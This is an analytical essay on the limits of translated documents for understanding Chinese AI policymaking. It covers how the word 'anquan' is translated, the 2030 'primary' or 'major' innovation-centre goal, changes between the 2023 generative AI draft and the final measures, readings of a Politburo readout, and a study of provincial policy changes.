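Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 raised the same question. In *Full text*, the official English version (Xi, 2026), Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. In DigiChina's Forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies looked at two more specific terms. "Controllability" (可控), she wrote, has long been common in Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi had used "loss of control" (失控) in January about future technologies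 in general, but this speech was his first known use of it for AI in particular.

She still didn't conclude that he shares the fears of foreign safety researchers. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may point to concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal defined human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, in the same Forum, saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Lu couldn't tell whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still requires little of the companies that build the underlying models.

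Translating *anquan* the same way every time could mislead an American official preparing for talks with China. If the word is always translated as "safety", Beijing will seem to share worries about AI escaping human control, and the official may propose joint work that the Chinese side understands as being about censorship or cyberattacks. An official who always reads "security" may miss a chance to cooperate, since Lu thinks safety is one of the few areas where the two countries' interests may begin to overlap.

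The official would do better to focus on the dangers that Chinese policymakers name, and what they do about them, than on the word *anquan*. The 2025 AI policy lists opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination, according to Trivium China, and none of these depends on how anyone translates *anquan*. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech is followed by more technical research on safety or only by tighter control of the industry. More research would be much better evidence of a shared concern.

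## What can translated documents not tell us about Chinese AI policymaking?

Even a careful reader of DigiChina's translations can misunderstand Chinese AI policymaking. A translator must choose one meaning where the Chinese allows several, regulators revise their drafts, leaders talk in private, and most local documents never appear in English.

### One word in the 2030 goal

The AIDP's best-known goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. "World" and "AI innovation centre" are easy to translate, but the word between them, 主要 (*zhuyao*), can mean "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could describe the world's one main centre or one of several major ones.

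Creemers and colleagues translated the goal in China's 2017 AI plan as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Another full translation, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world", which is awkward but a little weaker. Kania helped produce the translation with "primary" but wrote "premier innovation center" in her part of the brief that Creemers and colleagues published the same day. "Premier" adds a ranking that the Chinese word doesn't require. China's state media are also inconsistent. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) begins with "a major global AI innovation center" and soon switches to "the world's major AI innovation center".

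An earlier passage in the plan uses the same words, 世界主要, in a phrase that Creemers and colleagues translated as "the world's major developed countries". The words plainly refer to several countries there, so "a major centre" is at least a possible reading of the 2030 goal.

The choice between "primary" and "major" matters to anyone asking whether China plans to displace the United States, because there can be only one "primary" centre, while a "major" one could exist alongside others. The same sentence of the plan also calls for "world-leading levels" of AI, so readers of a translation that used "major" would still have concluded that China wanted to be at the front, but they would have had less reason to think it wanted to be there alone.

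DigiChina isn't responsible for the strongest wording, "premier", which The Diplomat used before DigiChina's translation appeared. The word appeared again six months after the translation in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A later South China Morning Post opinion piece, *China is on track to be world AI leader by 2030*, presents it as a quotation from the plan.

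The best remedy is to print the Chinese original with the translation. DigiChina did this for the CAC's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, putting the full original below the English with a link to an archived copy. Readers who don't know Chinese can't check the translation against the original, but they can compare two translations and ask someone who knows Chinese about the differences.

### From a draft to a rule that someone enforces

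Article 2 of that draft is one such place. In DigiChina's translation, the rules apply to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and also to the provision of services to the public. In *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina Forum from the same month, Helen Toner of CSET thought it "ambitious and unusual" to hold researchers to such standards, and was puzzled that the later articles covered only providers.

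The Chinese law firm Han Kun read Article 2 as covering research, development and use "to provide services to the public". On that reading, a laboratory that offers nothing to the public is outside the rules, and most of the contradiction Toner saw disappears. The Chinese grammar supports this reading because it makes developing or using a product and serving the public a single condition. But Toner was one of the draft's four translators, so someone else's English didn't mislead her. The drafters may have written a sentence that experts could read in two ways.

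Regulators removed the doubt in the final measures, published in July. The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) listed the narrower scope first among four major changes from the draft.

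Regulators also gave way on accuracy. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, had pointed out in the Forum that AI models learn patterns and can't tell truth from falsehood, and that the draft didn't define truth. The final measures ask providers to make an effort where the draft had demanded a result:

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to improve it |
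| Training data | Providers must "ensure" its accuracy | Providers take "effective measures" to improve it |
| Research | No explicit exemption | Exempt if it involves no service to the public |
| Forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Act "promptly", for example by retraining |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change is smaller than the first row suggests, because the final measures still forbid "fake and harmful information".

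DigiChina doesn't seem to have translated the final text of China's generative AI measures. AGORA, CSET's database of AI rules, has DigiChina's translation of the draft, but its copy of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses China Law Translate's version. The Australian National University's library also uses DigiChina for the draft and China Law Translate's *Interim Measures* (2023) for the final text.

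Differences between the English translations of the draft and final measures can reflect the translators' word choices as well as changes to the rules. For instance, "secure and reliable" software in the draft becomes "safe and reliable" software in the final measures only because the translators chose different words for *anquan*.

Neither text shows why regulators changed their minds. The CAC approved the measures on 23 May, only 13 days after comments on the draft closed. Six other government bodies, including the ministries of science and industry, agreed to the final version. Either companies' objections or pressure from those ministries could explain the softer wording. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the legal researchers Sun and Zeng had to infer what the comments probably contained from public statements by companies and lawyers.

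Forecasts based on a draft can go out of date quickly. Toner expected the draft's data requirements to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble the huge datasets they needed. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that shocked global markets. Toner may still have been right about the draft, since regulators never brought that version into force. She and Chen had both written that the text might change, but a reader who remembered only the forecast would have underestimated Chinese AI.

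Even the final text of a rule doesn't show how officials will apply it. In the 2023 Forum, Triolo doubted that the CAC, whose experience was in policing online content, had the technical skill to evaluate AI models. He expected the rules to work mainly as a deterrent at first. In a note to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of a later national standard, the translators similarly write that it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

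DigiChina has tried to fill this gap by studying the regulator itself. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator*, a preview of a longer DigiChina report on the CAC, begins with the agency's first cybersecurity review. The CAC opened it in July 2021 against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market. The text of a rule allowing such reviews can't show which company the agency will review first, or when.

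### One readout, several readings

On 25 April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI. According to Xinhua's readout, he made suggestions and the members then "engaged in discussion". The readout mostly paraphrases Xi, with one paragraph on risk, and doesn't include Zheng's suggestions or anything the other members said.

The specialists in DigiChina's Forum drew different conclusions from this short text. Toner was struck by how consistent it was with earlier Party messaging, despite the changes in the technology. The text didn't mention language models, AI agents or AGI, and Zheng worked in the older field of computer vision. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noticed that Xi had spoken of "unprecedented" risks, and called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia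 AI agreed that the word was new and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But they pointed out that Chinese leaders had already called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, and concluded that Xi was giving existing priorities more emphasis without changing direction.

These readings are partly compatible, since Toner compared the readout with what had happened in AI and Singer compared it with what Xi had said before. They differ more clearly on what would happen next. Singer expected "imminent regulatory action", whereas Wagner and Zhou doubted the speech would speed things up much, because standards bodies already had detailed plans.

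Without a transcript, the best way to decide between the competing readings is to compare what regulators did afterwards with what they had already planned. Singer's reading would be stronger if regulators had soon imposed safety requirements that weren't in those plans, or had given an agency the staff to run the early-warning system Xi asked for.

So far, events fit Wagner and Zhou's view better. The draft rules on AI companions came eight months after the session, and regulators could well have written them without it. As Lu noted in July 2026, the developers of the underlying models still face few requirements.

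The specialists disagreed even more about strategy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by putting AI to use, without racing towards AGI. Triolo concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Each could cite Xi, who stressed practical applications but also spoke of winning "superiority in the field of AI".

Triolo explains that Xi uses study sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. Most officials aren't in the room, so they probably learn his preferences at least partly from the published readout. A readout is therefore fairly good evidence of what leaders want officials to do, but much weaker evidence of what the leaders fear or how they settled an argument. Toner allowed that the Politburo might present its priorities to outsiders differently from how it thinks about them.

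### What happens outside Beijing

DigiChina's best-known AI translations are of national documents, but provinces and cities have a lot of freedom in how they carry out national policy. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) measured how often AI policy changes at each level of government. Only about 22% of the almost five million documents in its collection come from national bodies and ministries.

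Chang and colleagues paired paragraphs from earlier documents with paragraphs from later ones. Experts first decided whether both paragraphs concerned the same policy. If so, they judged whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one. The researchers trained a language model on 1,000 of these judgments, then applied it to about 66,000 pairs on AI dated between 1980 and 2024.

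The model identified a broadening, narrowing or reversal in 9.7% of 597 national pairs, 7.6% of 3,078 ministerial pairs and 1.6% of 62,378 provincial pairs. These rates seem to be a strong reason to translate national documents first, since policy changes most at that level.

But much of the gap arises because unrelated pairs were more common in the provinces. Among pairs about the same policy, the model detected a change in roughly half of the national and ministerial ones and a quarter of the provincial ones. Because the provinces issue so many documents, they still account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,300 changes it detected. Someone who read only national and ministerial documents would miss these provincial changes.

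The provincial average also hides large differences. The share was 15.5% in Anhui and 0.5% in Jilin, which supplied more than a quarter of all the provincial pairs. A translator with time for only a few local documents would probably learn more from Anhui's.

These figures are rough, because even experts find the direction of a change hard to judge. In a test of 119 pairs, two experts both labelled 20 as continuing, broadening or narrowing a policy, but they chose the same label for only seven of those 20.

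Chang and colleagues also argue that Chinese AI policy has not tightened steadily in the way Western media often suggest, since the model found 1,147 broadenings under Xi and only 86 narrowings. This doesn't follow from their data, because they count added obligations and stricter requirements as broadening, so some of the 1,147 may be cases of tightening.

Research on a single place can show what national documents leave out, such as what local officials and companies have built. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes the city's computing centres, the industries that use them and its local AGI projects. A study like this takes far more work than translating a plan, and nobody could do one for every Chinese city.

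### Critics, and what could supplement the texts

Chang and colleagues criticise the usual practice of studying policy documents closely, one at a time. They argue that governments often change course quietly, and may do so through a different agency or under a different subject. China introduced its Zero-COVID policy in 2020 as epidemic control, but justified lifting it in 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability. DigiChina picks documents by topic, so it could miss a similar change in AI policy if the change appeared in a document about employment or energy.

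They criticize a method, not DigiChina. They still consider policy texts good evidence, and they propose comparing many more of them. This would reduce the problem of selection, but it wouldn't address secrecy because their collection leaves out classified and internal Party documents.

Some of the most useful warnings about reading Chinese documents come from DigiChina's own contributors. One is Creemers's warning about phrases meant only to soothe rival officials. Another comes from Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, who argued in the 2025 Forum against treating China as a special case when governments everywhere are investing in AI under similar pressures. DigiChina's defenders can fairly say that it has never presented its translations as a complete account.

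The Forums only partly solve the problem, however. The contributors in 2025 brought different expertise, but they all depended on the same readout for what had happened at the session. Their disagreement gives readers good reason not to trust any one interpretation too much, but it adds little new evidence about the meeting. Interviews, fieldwork and spending data can provide new evidence, as Singer and Sheehan's work on state venture capital funds did for the AIDP.

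Machine translation mainly helps with selection, because a researcher using today's models can read hundreds of provincial documents that no think tank would have paid to translate. Early results were rough. *Cyberspace Administration of China draft of regulation*, a post on LessWrong, provided an automatic translation of the 2023 draft that was clumsy but conveyed the main points. Sidley's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), a law firm's copy of the final rules, also reads like machine output, with one garbled sentence that seems to say existing laws wrote the measures.

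That researcher still has to work out which of them matter. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and three other leading models of 2025 the same task as their experts. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, all four scored below 0.3 against the experts' labels, while two experts scored 0.53 against each other. A much smaller model they trained on the experts' labels scored 0.52. In this test, training on expert labels helped more than using a larger model, though newer models may do better without such training.
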